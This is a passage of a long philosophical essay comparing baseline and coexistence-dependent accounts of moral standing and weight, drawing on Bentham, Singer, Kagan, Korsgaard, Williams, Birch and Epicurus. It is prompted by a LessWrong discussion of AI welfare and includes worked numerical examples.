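# Baseline moral standing, and moral weight that depends on coexistence

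## What moral standing and moral weight are, and what is in dispute

A being has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake, meaning that what happens to it gives others a reason to act, apart from any effect on anyone else. Almost everyone today grants moral standing to other people, many grant it to dogs and pigs, and almost nobody grants it to stones. Philosophers disagree about which features give a being standing. They also disagree about moral weight, which is how much the interests of a being with standing count compared with the interests of others.

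Two views of moral standing and moral weight conflict. On the baseline view, every being that can feel or reason has some moral standing, whatever its relation to us. On the contingent view, a being's moral weight depends on a relation to us, such as an agreement we could reach with it, an alliance, or a way for both sides to live without gravely harming each other. Where no such relation is possible, the weight can be zero.

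Both positions appeared in 2026 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, in the comments under the post *Sympathy for the Model, or, Welfare Concerns as Takeover Risk*. The discussion began with the welfare of AI systems and widened to other beings. One commenter professed "some level of empathy to any sentient being" and gave the example of a spacecraft that comes upon a planet of intelligent aliens. Its pilot, human or not, should value the aliens' lives and avoid harming them. Another commenter replied with the example of aliens who intend to exterminate humanity for its planet and cannot share the space. This commenter argued that such aliens should get no weight, because weight depends on whether we could ally with a being and survive the attempt. The same commenter also gave the example of the Guinea worm, a parasite that grows inside people and that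 health campaigners hope to make extinct.

The two commenters disagreed less than the tone of the thread suggests. The defender of alliances also wanted to spare peaceful aliens, if only to avoid a war, and the first commenter's empathy doesn't require surrendering to conquerors. Their remaining disagreement is hard to state without some distinctions that the thread mostly blurred.

### Sentience, sapience and standing

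Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Sapience covers the higher capacities of reasoning, self-awareness and the ability to respond to reasons. An ordinary adult human has both. A newborn is sentient but not yet sapient, and we can at least imagine an alien that reasons well but feels nothing.

The difference matters when someone proposes one of the two as the ground of standing. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Theories of Moral Considerability* (2022), a short primer, surveys five theories of what makes a being deserve consideration. One, ratiocentrism, holds that adult humans deserve it because they act on reasons, not merely on impulse. As the primer points out, this theory plausibly includes rational aliens but implausibly excludes infants and people with severe mental disabilities. The baseline view avoids this exclusion because it treats either capacity as enough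 for standing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if and only if it matters, to some degree, for its own sake. The reasons that make up moral status must also be impartial, so that every moral agent has them, even an intelligent Martian. They cannot arise from contracts, joint commitments or special relationships. A child's moral status therefore gives everyone a reason not to kill the child, and the bond of parenthood gives the child's parent an additional one.

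Requiring that standing not rest on relations comes close to settling the dispute by definition. A being whose whole claim on us rests on a possible alliance would then have no standing, and the contingent view would reduce to a denial that such beings matter. A fairer definition keeps "for its own sake" and leaves open where the reason comes from. Friendship shows that a reason to care about someone for her own sake can depend on a relationship. I may care about a friend for her own sake, and would help her even against my own interests, although I would have no such special reason had we never met.

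### Counting at all and counting equally

Kenneth Goodpaster's article "On Being Morally Considerable" (1978) separated two questions that earlier writers had often treated as one. A being is morally considerable if it deserves some consideration from moral agents. Its moral significance is a comparative matter: how much it counts when its interests collide with somebody else's. In the vocabulary adopted above, considerability is standing and significance is weight. (Usage varies. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats "standing" and "status" as synonyms and warns that "considerability" is extremely ambiguous.)

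Goodpaster needed the distinction because he thought that being alive was enough for moral considerability. Manchester University's *Animal Rights and Animal Welfare*, a set of course slides, lists as one objection to his view that equality among all living things is absurd. The distinction answers this objection because a cabbage could be considerable without being as significant as a child. Goodpaster also distinguished considerability from rights, so on his view a being can deserve consideration without having a right to anything in particular.

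A simple formula makes the first distinction precise. Let *a* be something an agent could do, let Δ be the gain or loss in welfare that *a* brings to a given being, and let *w* be that being's moral weight. The score of the choice is the sum, over every being affected, of weight times gain or loss:

V(*a*) = w₁Δ₁(*a*) + w₂Δ₂(*a*) + … + wₙΔₙ(*a*)

The agent picks the option with the highest score. In this bookkeeping, having standing amounts to having a weight above zero.

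Suppose a landowner wants to drain a pond in which one toad lives. Draining it at once would bring the landowner 10 units of welfare and cost the toad 40, since the toad would die. Carrying the toad to a poorer pond first would leave the landowner with 9 units and cost the toad 15. Leaving the pond alone changes nothing for either of them. The landowner's weight is 1. The toad's weight decides the matter:

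| Weight of the toad | Leave the pond | Drain at once | Move the toad, then drain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 − 40 = −30 | 9 − 15 = −6 | Leave the pond |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 | Move the toad |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | Drain at once |

The claim that the toad counts is therefore weaker than the claim that it counts as much as a person, and the two lead to different conduct. If the toad has a weight of 0.03, draining at once scores 8.8 and moving the toad scores 8.55, so the landowner drains the pond just as he would if the toad counted for nothing. His choice changes at a weight of 0.04. An onlooker who saw him drain the pond could not tell whether he gave the toad a small weight or none.

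How much a being loses by dying is distinct from how much moral weight it has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both think, on different grounds, that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human but not very bad for most animals. If they are right, we have a much stronger reason to save the human than to save a rabbit, even if both have the same moral weight, because the rabbit has less to lose. A strong preference for saving humans is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that animals have less moral weight. McMahan does assign animals a lower status, but he argues for that separately.

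Two theories of animal rights also show that who counts is a separate question from how much they count. As summarized in the Manchester University slides, Tom Regan gave equal rights to every "subject of a life", which includes at least mammals over a year old. Mary Anne Warren gave rights to all sentient animals, a larger class, but held that these rights are unequal and, for most of the animals, weaker than the rights Regan proposed. Settling who counts also leaves practical questions open. As 1000-Word Philosophy observes, even someone certain that all sentient beings deserve consideration could not tell whether eating meat is wrong without knowing what rights animals have or how to weigh their interests.

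The formula has limits, and both sides of the dispute will want to go beyond it at some point. It suits utilitarians, who judge an act by the total welfare it produces. Many other philosophers think that some reasons for treating a being well come before any such total and may conflict with it, and that anyone who ignores those reasons wrongs the being itself. On this view, a right rules out some acts before anyone compares totals. The formula also adds up individuals without limit, so a tiny weight multiplied by an enormous population can outweigh everything else. Only a weight of zero avoids this, which is why the defender of alliances insisted on exactly zero for the conquering aliens.

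### Four explanations of one killing

Suppose a tiger wanders into a village and the villagers shoot it. Several participants in the LessWrong thread used similar cases and drew different conclusions from them. The shooting is compatible with at least four beliefs about the tiger.

The villagers may believe that the tiger has no moral standing. On that view, the harm that the shooting does to the tiger needs no justification, and a rifle differs from a trap only in cost and risk.

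Or they may believe that the tiger's life counts but that their children's lives count for more. The reason against killing it is then pro tanto, meaning that it always counts for something but other reasons can outweigh it. Such a reason still matters when it is outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a moral residue in the case of beings of the highest status, in that we have reason to regret the circumstances even when we are right to override the presumption against harming them. With the tiger the effect is more practical. As one commenter described it, you try to capture the animal as long as you have the tools, and you kill it only if you lack them.

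Liability to harm is a separate concept. A person is liable if he has lost his right against a particular harm through what he does or threatens. If the villagers' attacker is a gunman rather than a tiger, they may shoot him while he is firing at them. Once they have disarmed him they may not torture him, because he never lost his right against torture. Only someone who had rights can lose one, so liability presupposes standing. (Whether a tiger, which cannot know better, can be liable is a further question.) The defender of alliances said instead that enemies' weight falls to almost nothing while they are trying to kill us and recovers when they surrender or the war ends. Both views permit shooting the attacker during a firefight, but they disagree about gratuitous cruelty to him, which remains a grave wrong if he has lost only one right and is hardly wrong at all if his interests have lost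 nearly all their weight.

Finally, the villagers may believe that the tiger stands outside justice. Duties of justice are duties toward someone who can claim them, and a tiger makes no agreements and cannot complain that anybody broke one. A villager who believes this can still hold that, although caging the tiger is not unjust to it, starving it in the cage would be wrong because it would be unkind to the tiger.

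Decent people might give a creature moral standing even if they kill it or applaud its extinction, as they may with the Guinea worm. To find out whether they do, we have to ask what else they would be willing to do to it, and whether they would choose a gentler option if they had one.

### Weak and strong forms of the two views

In its weak form, the baseline view holds that the interests of any sentient or sapient being give every moral agent a pro tanto reason to respect them, which a sufficiently weighty opposing reason can defeat. Warren's rule for animals that are not moral agents, "no harm without good reason", is a version of this. The strong form adds a right or minimum standard of treatment that no gain to others can override. Regan's principle that nobody may use a being with inherent value as a mere resource is an example. The strong form requires much more argument, and a counterexample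 that refutes it may leave the weak form intact.

The contingent view also has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a being has zero moral weight if we could not stand in the right relation to it. The defender of alliances explicitly held this form, claiming that when an alliance will clearly never be possible, a being loses even the negligible weight we might keep in reserve for a future peace. In the weak form, the relation determines only how much we owe a being, or which duties we have toward it, and a being outside every such relation may still have some standing.

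The weak contingent view is compatible with both forms of the baseline view. It fits the weak baseline if distance from us never reduces a being's weight to zero, and it fits the strong baseline if the relation affects only what we owe above the floor. Some people hold both views. A commenter in the same thread gave flies very little weight but would never torment one for fun, and said that what mattered most was whether a creature could function as part of society. The commenter considered dogs very junior members of society, with basic rights such as protection from cruelty.

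*Towards a Contractualist Account of Moral Considerability* starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which explains wrongness by appeal to principles that nobody could reasonably reject. It argues that more beings deserve consideration under such a theory than are properly represented in the ideal agreement, and that they could include every natural organism. If that is right, moral claims can come from an agreement and still belong to beings who are not properly represented in it.

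The strong contingent view contradicts both forms of the baseline view if there are, or could be, sentient or sapient beings with whom no suitable relation is possible. Without such beings, the two views would agree about who counts and differ only over why. The defender of alliances thought this had been roughly the human situation for some eighty years, during which the moral community had come to include more or less the entire species. That description is generous, given how many wars there were in that period. But the overlap between the views explains why people can go a long time without discovering which one they hold, and why people debating them turn so quickly to aliens and parasites.

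### Loaned weight

A being with no moral weight of its own may still be protected by what the thread calls loaned weight, which is consideration we give a being only because someone with standing cares about it. Suppose a parent loves a child, and the child loves goldfish. The parent then has a reason to be kind to the goldfish, but only because the child cares about them. If the child decides it prefers cats, the goldfish are "out of luck", because the child has taken back the weight it loaned them. In the formula, the goldfish keep a weight of zero, and their death counts as a loss to the child.

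The Manchester University slides attribute to Aquinas and Kant the view that our duties concerning animals are indirect. On this view, we have no duties to animals themselves. Their protection comes from our duties to other people, whose property we might damage, or to ourselves, since cruelty harms our moral sensibility. These may be good reasons to protect animals, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, they are not reasons for the animal's sake, and treating a being as if it had moral status is not the same as its having that status.

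It is often unclear whether a given protection is a loan. The commenter who introduced the term applied it to farm pigs, because the law punishes mistreatment of a pig right up to the slaughterhouse and then permits its humane killing. The commenter argued that actual moral weight does not work like that, but perhaps it does if the weight is small. If an animal matters a little in its own right, Warren's rule would produce a law that forbids hurting it for no good reason but counts food as a good reason for killing it. The same question arises for human infants. Some contractualists argue that people may refuse any agreement that leaves their children unprotected, and critics reply that this protects the children for the parents' sake.

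To test whether a creature's moral weight comes from others' concern for it, we can imagine that no one cares about it and ask whether any reason to treat it well remains. This is hard to imagine for pigs and infants because so many people care about them. A parasitic worm is a better test case in this respect because no one is fond of it.

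## Sentience and sapience as grounds for a baseline

If we have any reason to treat a creature well when nobody cares about it, that reason must lie in something about the creature itself. The most familiar candidate is its capacity to suffer. Bentham, in *A Utilitarian View*, an extract from his treatise of 1789, asked why the law protected human beings from torment but not other animals. He explained that people made their laws out of mutual fear, and that animals had no comparable means of making themselves feared, but he did not think this justified the difference. He argued that the number of a creature's legs was no better reason for abandoning it to a tormentor than the blackness of a man's skin. He also rejected the ability to reason as the dividing line, since a grown horse or dog reasons better than a month-old infant. For Bentham, the question about animals was not "Can they reason?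 nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?"

In his remark about fear, which bears directly on the contingent view, Bentham granted that the power to threaten others explains whom the law protects, but denied that it settles whom the law ought to protect. Otto (2020) points out in *Bentham and the "Famous Footnote"* that the passage opposes cruelty to animals but not all killing of them. Bentham thought we may kill animals that "molest us", because we would be worse off if they lived and they are no worse off dead. Bentham, one of the first defenders of the baseline view, would therefore not have objected to painlessly exterminating a harmful parasite.

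### The argument from sentience

Peter Singer gave Bentham's thought its best-known modern form. Singer (1986), in *All Animals Are Equal*, an essay he first published in 1974, argued that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against the stone's interests, because it has none. A mouse does have an interest in not being tormented, because it will suffer if it is. Put together, what Bentham and Singer wrote yields this argument:

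1. Suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it.
2. That badness gives anyone who could prevent the suffering, or avoid causing it, a pro tanto reason to do so.
3. Neither the sufferer's species nor its usefulness to us makes the suffering any less bad for the sufferer.
4. So every being that can suffer has moral standing.

A parallel argument covers beings that can enjoy things but never suffer, if there are any.

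It is hard to deny that suffering is bad for the sufferer, if "suffering" means an experience that feels bad. A marathon runner may welcome the pain of the last mile as part of an achievement, but she probably wouldn't want the same pain while resting at home. People with a rare neurological condition called pain asymbolia say that they feel pain but do not mind it, which suggests that the unpleasantness matters rather than the bare sensation. The premise that suffering is bad doesn't cover painless death, which is why Bentham could accept it and go on eating meat.

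The claim about species and usefulness is also secure as stated. A kick hurts a stray dog as much as it hurts a sheepdog. But someone who thinks moral weight depends on coexistence can agree that the kick is just as bad for the stray, and even that a worm's pain, if it has any, is bad for the worm. They deny that this badness gives *us* a reason.

The whole argument therefore depends on the second premise. Thomas Nagel defended something like it in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). When I have a bad headache, I want it to stop because of how it feels, and I can see that there is a reason to stop it without thinking about whose headache it is. If the reason lies in how the pain feels, then it is equally a reason for you. An egoist will answer that "how it feels" always means how it feels to me. Retributivists, who hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, will want an exception for that suffering.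 Their exception matters little here, since it depends on what someone has done, and a worm has done nothing to deserve pain.

Singer supported the premise by an appeal to consistency. We don't think that a stranger's suffering matters less because of his race, and Singer saw no better ground for disregarding suffering because of the sufferer's species or intelligence. This is a strong reply to anyone who cites species alone, but it is weaker against the contingent view, because whether we can live with another being, unlike skin color, affects how much we must give up to consider its interests. Still, what we would have to give up can outweigh a reason without cancelling it. If I would die by sparing an animal, I may kill it, but its pain can still give me a reason to kill it quickly. Given Singer's argument, anyone who wants a weight of exactly zero must at least explain why the impossibility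 of coexistence cancels the reason altogether.

### Humans with severe cognitive disabilities

Many people would object that moral standing depends on some higher capacity rather than suffering, such as reasoning, language or self-awareness, which humans have and other animals lack. In reply, Singer asked whether an experimenter who is willing to perform a painful experiment on an animal to save many lives would also perform it on an orphaned human infant. He made the infant an orphan to set aside the feelings of parents, so any protection the infant has cannot be what the previous section called loaned weight. Adult apes, cats and mice are more aware of what is happening to them than an infant is, so an experimenter who would use them but not the infant cannot be relying on awareness.

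One might reply that the infant will grow into a reasoning adult. Singer answered that anyone who gives this reply must also oppose abortion on the same ground, and that the reply doesn't apply to a human being with severe and irreversible brain damage. The general argument is that any capacity that would exclude all other animals would also exclude some human beings. If those human beings have standing, the capacity is not necessary for standing.

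In *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism*, Figdor calls the usual reply special pleading because it counts a cognitive capacity when animals do worse than humans on it, but not when some humans do worse than animals. Calling one group of humans normal and the other disabled does not help, because the distinction only reflects how common the capacity is among humans. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, objects to the whole comparison. In *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005), she argued that philosophers who make it know little about the people they describe, and that a list of psychological capacities leaves out the moral importance of someone's place in a family and a human community.

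If we are sure that every human being has standing, these cases show that reasoning and language are not required for it. They do not show that sentience is the basis instead, since someone could argue that these people count because they are human.

### Bernard Williams on partiality to humans

The English philosopher Bernard Williams said this in his essay "The Human Prejudice". *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends the essay against Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Williams began by denying that anything matters from the point of view of the universe. He thought human beings still matter more to us, and that "it's a human being" works as a reason in our moral thinking without further support. When challenged, racists and sexists tend to cite supposed differences in intelligence that turn out to be rationalizations. People who care about human beings as such mostly offer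 no justification of that kind, and Williams thought this was because the concern is at least as basic as anything they could cite for it.

He then demanded the same justification from critics of partiality, who propose some other property, usually sentience or rationality. If they answer that this property matters to us, so does being human. If they answer that the world is simply better for containing such properties, they have brought back the cosmic point of view that everyone had agreed to give up.

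Savulescu answered that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagined that we discover half of our neighbors are made of silicon instead of carbon. We would probably not be much bothered, so species cannot be what we care about. Grau replies that the silicon neighbors would still be human in the everyday sense, which is older than genetics and was never about chemistry. This defends Williams against the example. But if silicon neighbors count as human because they have lived among us, "human" has come to mean something like "one of us", and defending partiality to a species becomes more like defending partiality to those with whom we share a life.

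Williams also attacked the idea of an impartial observer who takes in every creature's suffering equally. He thought that anyone who did this would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu objected that this observer overlooks happiness. Grau suspects that happiness would be little consolation to any sane observer, just as it would be to someone asked to build a happy world on the torture of one child. The argument from sentience does not need such an observer. Its claim is that each of us has a reason to help when we meet a creature whose suffering we could prevent. Our inability to care equally about all suffering limits what anyone can demand of us, but suffering we never attend to may still give us a reason to help.

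Williams's defense of partiality gives the contingent view only limited support, because it is an objection to counting animals and humans equally and is compatible with the weak form of the baseline view. He asked what we should do if wiser and better aliens decided that the universe would improve without us, and he suspected that his opponents would collaborate with them. Singer accepted that if a fair-minded judge found that only our removal could avert much greater misery, it would be right to side with the judge. Williams thought that loyalty to one's species, like loyalty to a threatened culture, could justify resistance. But loyalty can justify taking one side without implying that the other side counts for nothing. A mother may rescue her own child first and still think that the other children in the water matter. Williams himself said that we have reasons to extend our sympathies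 to other animals.

### Counting without counting equally

Singer held that like interests count equally, so equally bad pains in a mouse and a man have the same weight. This does not require us to treat the two alike, because their interests differ. In Singer's example, concern for American children would require us to teach them to read, while concern for pigs may require only that we leave them with other pigs, with enough food and room to run. But someone can accept all four steps of the argument from sentience and still think that a mouse's pain counts for less.

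Shelly Kagan has developed the most detailed view of this kind. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), he defends what he calls hierarchy against "unitarianism", his name for the view that all beings with standing have the same moral status. He argues that the features that give a being standing come in degrees, and that a being with more of them counts for more unless something explains why not. People have more of these features than dogs do, and dogs have more than flies.

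In terms of the formula from the previous section, unitarians give every sentient being the same *w*, and Kagan lets *w* vary with the being's capacities. Suppose a vet has one dose of a painkiller, which would spare a dog 30 units of pain or a man 20. With equal weights, the dog should get it. If the dog's weight is 0.5 and the man's is 1, the dog's claim comes to 15 and the man should get it. If the man has only a mild headache of 5 units, the dog should get the dose on both views. These numbers are only for illustration, and Kagan doesn't claim to know the right ones. An animal with a lower weight can therefore still have a stronger claim than a human being, and Kagan thinks our treatment of animals is a moral horror on his view as much as on Singer's.

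Kagan also argues for hierarchy from fair distribution. Many philosophers hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. A mouse's life contains much less welfare than even a fairly unlucky person's. If mice and people had the same status, then as a matter of justice we ought to favor the mouse whenever we could give the same benefit to either a mouse or an unlucky person. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that the mouse's claim must be weaker. Crummett (2020), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, replies that the same reasoning, somewhat modified, undermines Kagan's own view. A unitarian can also reply that we should distrust our sense of absurdity here, since nearly all of us grew up favoring our own species and have a great deal to lose by changing our minds.

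Hierarchy also has awkward consequences. Beings with capacities far above ours would count for more than we do, which Kagan finds humbling but acceptable. Humans with severe cognitive impairments would count for less than other humans. Kagan softens this by appealing to what he calls modal personhood, the fact that these humans could have been persons, by which he means beings with advanced capacities for thought and agency. He thinks this raises their status above that of animals with similar minds, though in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) he admitted that he was not confident anyone could defend the idea adequately. It is puzzling why a capacity that someone never had and never will have should matter so much. Ordinary adults also differ in their capacities, so they would seem to differ in status. Kagan's preferred remedy in the book is a small number of broad levels, perhaps five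 or six, with all ordinary adults on the same one, because a finer scale would be too hard for us to live by.

Figdor has a more basic objection to ranking by cognition. Comparative psychologists increasingly study human memory or communication as one evolved variant among others, rather than as the standard the others fail to reach. On that approach, she argues, a difference between two evolved capacities cannot by itself make one life more valuable than another, and anyone who thinks it can must already have assumed that the human version is worth more. This counts most directly against philosophers who place all humans above all animals. Kagan doesn't, but he still needs to explain why having more agency should make a being's pain count for more. If he can't, the weights should be equal. Either way, every sentient being has a weight above zero, which is all the baseline view requires.

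### The argument from sapience

A different tradition bases moral status on reason. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky named sentience and sapience as the two criteria that people commonly link to moral status, separately or together. On the common view they described, many animals have some status because they are sentient, and humans have a higher status because they are also sapient. They defined sentience more broadly than this report does, to include any conscious experience, whether or not it feels good or bad.

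Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument for sapience in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He held that rational beings are ends in themselves, whom nobody may use merely as a means, and that beings without reason are things with only relative worth. His reasoning is compressed, and scholars disagree about it. On one influential reconstruction, when I choose to do something for a reason, I treat my goal as worth pursuing. Most of my goals have worth only because a rational being has chosen them, so I must regard my own power of rational choice as a source of value. Every other rational being has the same grounds for regarding her own power of choice this way. I must therefore treat her as an end, as I treat myself.

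The argument applies to any rational being, so it would protect an intelligent alien, friendly or not. Its weakest step is the last one. I might grant that your goals have value for you, and that you are entitled to think so, and still ask why that should be a reason for me. The second premise of the argument from sentience is open to the same question. Kantians try to answer it by arguing that reasons are public, so that I cannot claim a reason for myself on grounds that you share equally and then refuse to recognize yours.

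Kant did not count animals as ends in themselves, and allowed only the indirect duties concerning them that the previous section described. Christine Korsgaard, a leading contemporary Kantian, argued in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that his own reasoning does not support this exclusion. She distinguished two senses in which a being can be an end in itself. In the first, it can join other rational beings in making moral laws that bind them all, which animals cannot do. In the second, what is good for it is worth caring about for its sake. Korsgaard argued that when we pursue food, comfort or the company of friends, we treat them as good and not merely as things we want. Most of these things are good for us because we are creatures whose lives can go well or badly, not because we are rational. If we take our good to matter on that basis, we have to accept that the good of other animals matters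 too, because their lives can also go well or badly.

On this account, we can have duties because we have reason, and we can have them to any being that can have a good. Korsgaard also agreed with Williams that nothing is important except to someone. Unlike him, she concluded that it makes hardly any sense to say that humans are more important than animals, because we would have to say to whom they are more important. Her argument and Singer's protect much the same beings, although she rejects utilitarianism and the adding up of welfare on which he relies. That makes the baseline view less dependent on any one moral theory, though it still depends on the shared assumption that what is good for one being can give a reason to another.

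### Beings that reason but do not suffer

Newborns are the test case for sentience without sapience, and most of us are sure that they have moral standing. To test whether sapience alone is enough, we would need a being that reasons but has no good or bad feelings, and there is no obvious example in nature.

In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagined conscious beings for whom the answer to Bentham's question, "Can they suffer?", is no. He called them Vulcans, after the logical people in *Star Trek*, though his are more extreme. A Vulcan sees, hears and thinks. It may want to advance science or bring up a family, but it feels no pleasure when it succeeds and no distress when it fails. Chalmers thought it would still be monstrous to kill a Vulcan for a small convenience, and concluded that the capacity to suffer is not necessary for moral status. He did think consciousness is necessary,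 so in his view a being that behaved just like us but had no experience would not matter in its own right.

The example does not test sapience alone, because a Vulcan, unlike a stone, both reasons and has conscious experience, and our reluctance to kill it might be a response to either. Suppose a being had nothing but a constant, neutral experience of the color blue. It would have no wishes and would not care if the experience stopped. Few people would think that switching it off wronged it. So bare consciousness does not seem to be enough to explain our reluctance to kill the Vulcan, and part of the explanation must be something about what the Vulcan wants.

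Luke Roelofs reached a similar conclusion in *Sentientism, Motivation, and Philosophical Vulcans* (2023), arguing that moral status depends on motivating consciousness, meaning any experience that presents its subject with reasons to act. Roelofs considered it too generous to say that any consciousness confers moral status, and probably too strict to say that only pleasure and suffering do. Pain gives its subject reasons to act, and the Vulcan's awareness that a proof is worth finishing might too. If so, the Vulcan has moral status because of a kind of experience, and the case becomes an argument for a broader sentientism.

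François Kammerer's *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022), by contrast, argues that consciousness probably does not have the moral significance that most of us attach to it, and that ethics should learn to do without it. Kammerer assumes materialism, the view that consciousness is some physical or functional feature of the brain. When we look inward, experience seems quite unlike any such feature, and its special value seems obvious. But if materialism is true, introspection misleads us about what experience is, so we should trust it less about the value of experience. Someone who accepts this argument, and who thinks the Vulcan matters without pleasure or pain, might find that it would still matter without any experience at all.

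An argument about preferences supports the same conclusion. Suppose a patient wants to know the truth about her diagnosis, and her doctor is sure that she would be happier not knowing. Most of us think the doctor should tell her, so we already respect what she wants and not only how she feels. Now imagine a being that has goals, plans for them and revises them in response to reasons, but has no experience. If we respected the patient's preference, why should this being's preferences not count too? In his book, Kagan treats agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals, as sufficient for standing even without sentience.

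The reply is that we care about the patient's preference because the doctor's lie matters to someone, and in the other case there is nobody to whom anything matters. Suppose the being wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If someone stops it, fewer paperclips exist, but it is hard to say who is worse off. We may sympathize more with a person who has lost the power to feel and wants it back, but perhaps only because we also value what she wants. The argument also needs some way to exclude thermostats and corporations, which can be said to have goals. Requiring the being to respond to reasons would exclude thermostats, but perhaps not every corporation.

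We have practical reasons to deal decently with powerful beings that have goals but no feelings, since they can retaliate or cooperate. The contingent view recognizes reasons of this kind, and they would disappear if the being were weak. Sapience, then, is a secure basis for standing when the reasoner is conscious and cares how things go. Chalmers and Kammerer disagree about reasoners that have no experience at all. Our intuitions were never trained on such cases, so it would be rash to rely much on either verdict.

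### When we do not know whether a being is sentient

A more pressing difficulty is that we often can't tell whether a creature feels anything. This is true of many small animals, including worms with only a few hundred nerve cells. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Jonathan Birch have proposed rules for such cases.

Sebo's rule, set out at length in *The Moral Circle* (2025), is that we should give a being at least some consideration if, given the evidence, there is a non-negligible chance that it matters morally. He and Robert Long had applied a version of the rule to AI systems in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023), where they treated a one-in-a-thousand chance as enough. We reason similarly about risks to people. A builder who sees a 1 per cent chance that somebody is asleep in a condemned house should check before knocking it down.

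A creature with a 1 per cent chance of sentience has ten times the chance that threshold requires, so we must take it into account. One method that Sebo has discussed for deciding how much it should count is to multiply the weight it would have if it were sentient by the probability that it is. Suppose that the landowner's pond from the previous section contains, instead of the toad, an invertebrate with a 1 per cent chance of sentience, and that its weight would be 0.1 if it were sentient. Its expected weight is 0.001. Draining the pond at once would harm it by up to 40 units, so that option scores 10 − 0.04 = 9.96. Moving it first scores 9 − 0.015 = 8.985, so the landowner may drain the pond at once. But if a slower way of draining would reduce his benefit by only 0.01 and halve the harm, that option scores 9.99 − 0.02 = 9.97, and he ought to choose it. The duty is very slight for one animal,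 but it would be overwhelming if the pond held a million of them.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch doubted that we can put trustworthy numbers on the probability of sentience, and he based his framework instead on whether a creature is a "sentience candidate". A creature is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to let us identify what might harm the creature and design precautions. For any candidate, we must consider which precautions are proportionate, meaning that they are adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than is reasonably necessary, and consistent with our other values and commitments. Birch wanted panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, to make that judgment, because it involves values on which scientists have no special authority.

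On Birch's rule, whether a creature given a 1 per cent chance of sentience counts as a candidate depends on the evidence for that figure. The creature may well be a candidate if the figure is based on real evidence, such as a plausible scientific theory on which it would be sentient and some studies of how it responds to injury. In that case, whoever runs the pond or the laboratory must consider proportionate precautions. If the figure is only a cautious guess about an animal that nobody has studied, the creature is not yet a candidate. It may be a priority for research, but it does not yet call for precautions of its own.

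The two rules therefore treat neglected creatures differently. Sebo's protects them at once, but it relies on a number that may be little better than a guess. Birch's avoids false precision, but it leaves an unstudied animal unprotected until someone takes an interest in it, and a panel of humans may be too ready to judge precautions disproportionate when they inconvenience humans. Both assume that if the creature does suffer, its suffering counts morally. A defender of the strong contingent view need not accept either rule, because on that view an enemy or a parasite gains no moral weight from being sentient, even if we are certain that it is.

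### Whether any property can give others a reason

This returns us to the gap in the second premise. According to one objection, even if we know everything about a creature's nervous system and know that it is in pain, nothing follows about what anyone has reason to do. On this view, reasons also depend on the person who is to act, so no property of a being can by itself create a reason for somebody else.

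Williams had a well-known theory of this sort. As Grau explains it, a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from motivations she already has. These include desires, loyalties, commitments and patterns of emotion, and she may use her imagination to work out what they involve. If a completely callous man could not come to care about a worm through such deliberation, the worm's pain gives him no reason to act. The baseline view, which says that the pain gives every moral agent a reason, would then be false as it stands.

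Savulescu replied that our reason to relieve pain comes from its badness, not from our disapproval of it, and that a parent who did not care about his children would still have reason to care. Grau complains that this asserts what Williams denied. He adds that, if there are reasons independent of our motivations, some of them might be reasons to favor human beings. Both points seem right. In Savulescu's favor, the alternative is very hard to believe in extreme cases. On Williams's theory, a torturer with no sympathy at all would have no reason to stop hurting a child. Many philosophers are more confident that he has such a reason than they are of any theory about where reasons come from.

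The objection also gives the contingent view only limited support, because it applies to a human victim as much as to a worm, and to the possibility of an alliance as much as to pain. By the same reasoning, the fact that we could live peacefully with some other being moves only people who already want peace. The defender of alliances can answer that nearly everyone does want peace and safety, so reasons based on cooperation are easy to find. This is a real advantage, but many people also hate their own pain for what it is like, are troubled by the pain of others when they picture it clearly, and expect others to take theirs seriously. Deliberation that starts from these attitudes can extend to an unloved animal. On Williams's theory, such people have a reason to spare it even if no alliance with it is possible. Only the claim that every conceivable agent has that reason depends on Savulescu's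 being right.

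## Moral standing as the product of agreement

On Williams's theory, a person's reasons depend on what she already cares about, and nearly everyone cares about not being attacked. The oldest form of the contingent view bases justice on that concern alone. It holds that people have duties of justice to one another because they have agreed, or would agree, not to harm one another, and that they have no such duties to anyone with whom they could not make such an agreement.

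### Epicurus and Hermarchus

Epicurus taught in Athens around 300 BC and left forty short sayings, the *Principal Doctrines*. In the thirty-first, he defined natural justice as "a contract of expediency, to prevent one man from harming or being harmed", in R. D. Hicks's translation. In the thirty-second, he concluded that there is neither justice nor injustice toward animals that cannot make such a contract, or toward peoples who "either could not or would not" make one. In the thirty-third, which *The Genealogy of Justice and Laws* (2022) quotes in Inwood and Gerson's translation, he denied that justice was ever "a thing in its own right" and said that it exists only where people who deal with one another have a pact.

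Sayings 34 and 35 explain why anyone would keep the pact when no one is watching. Injustice is bad only because the wrongdoer fears punishment, and he can never be sure of escaping it, even if he has escaped ten thousand times. A man who kills a wolf has no such punishment to fear.

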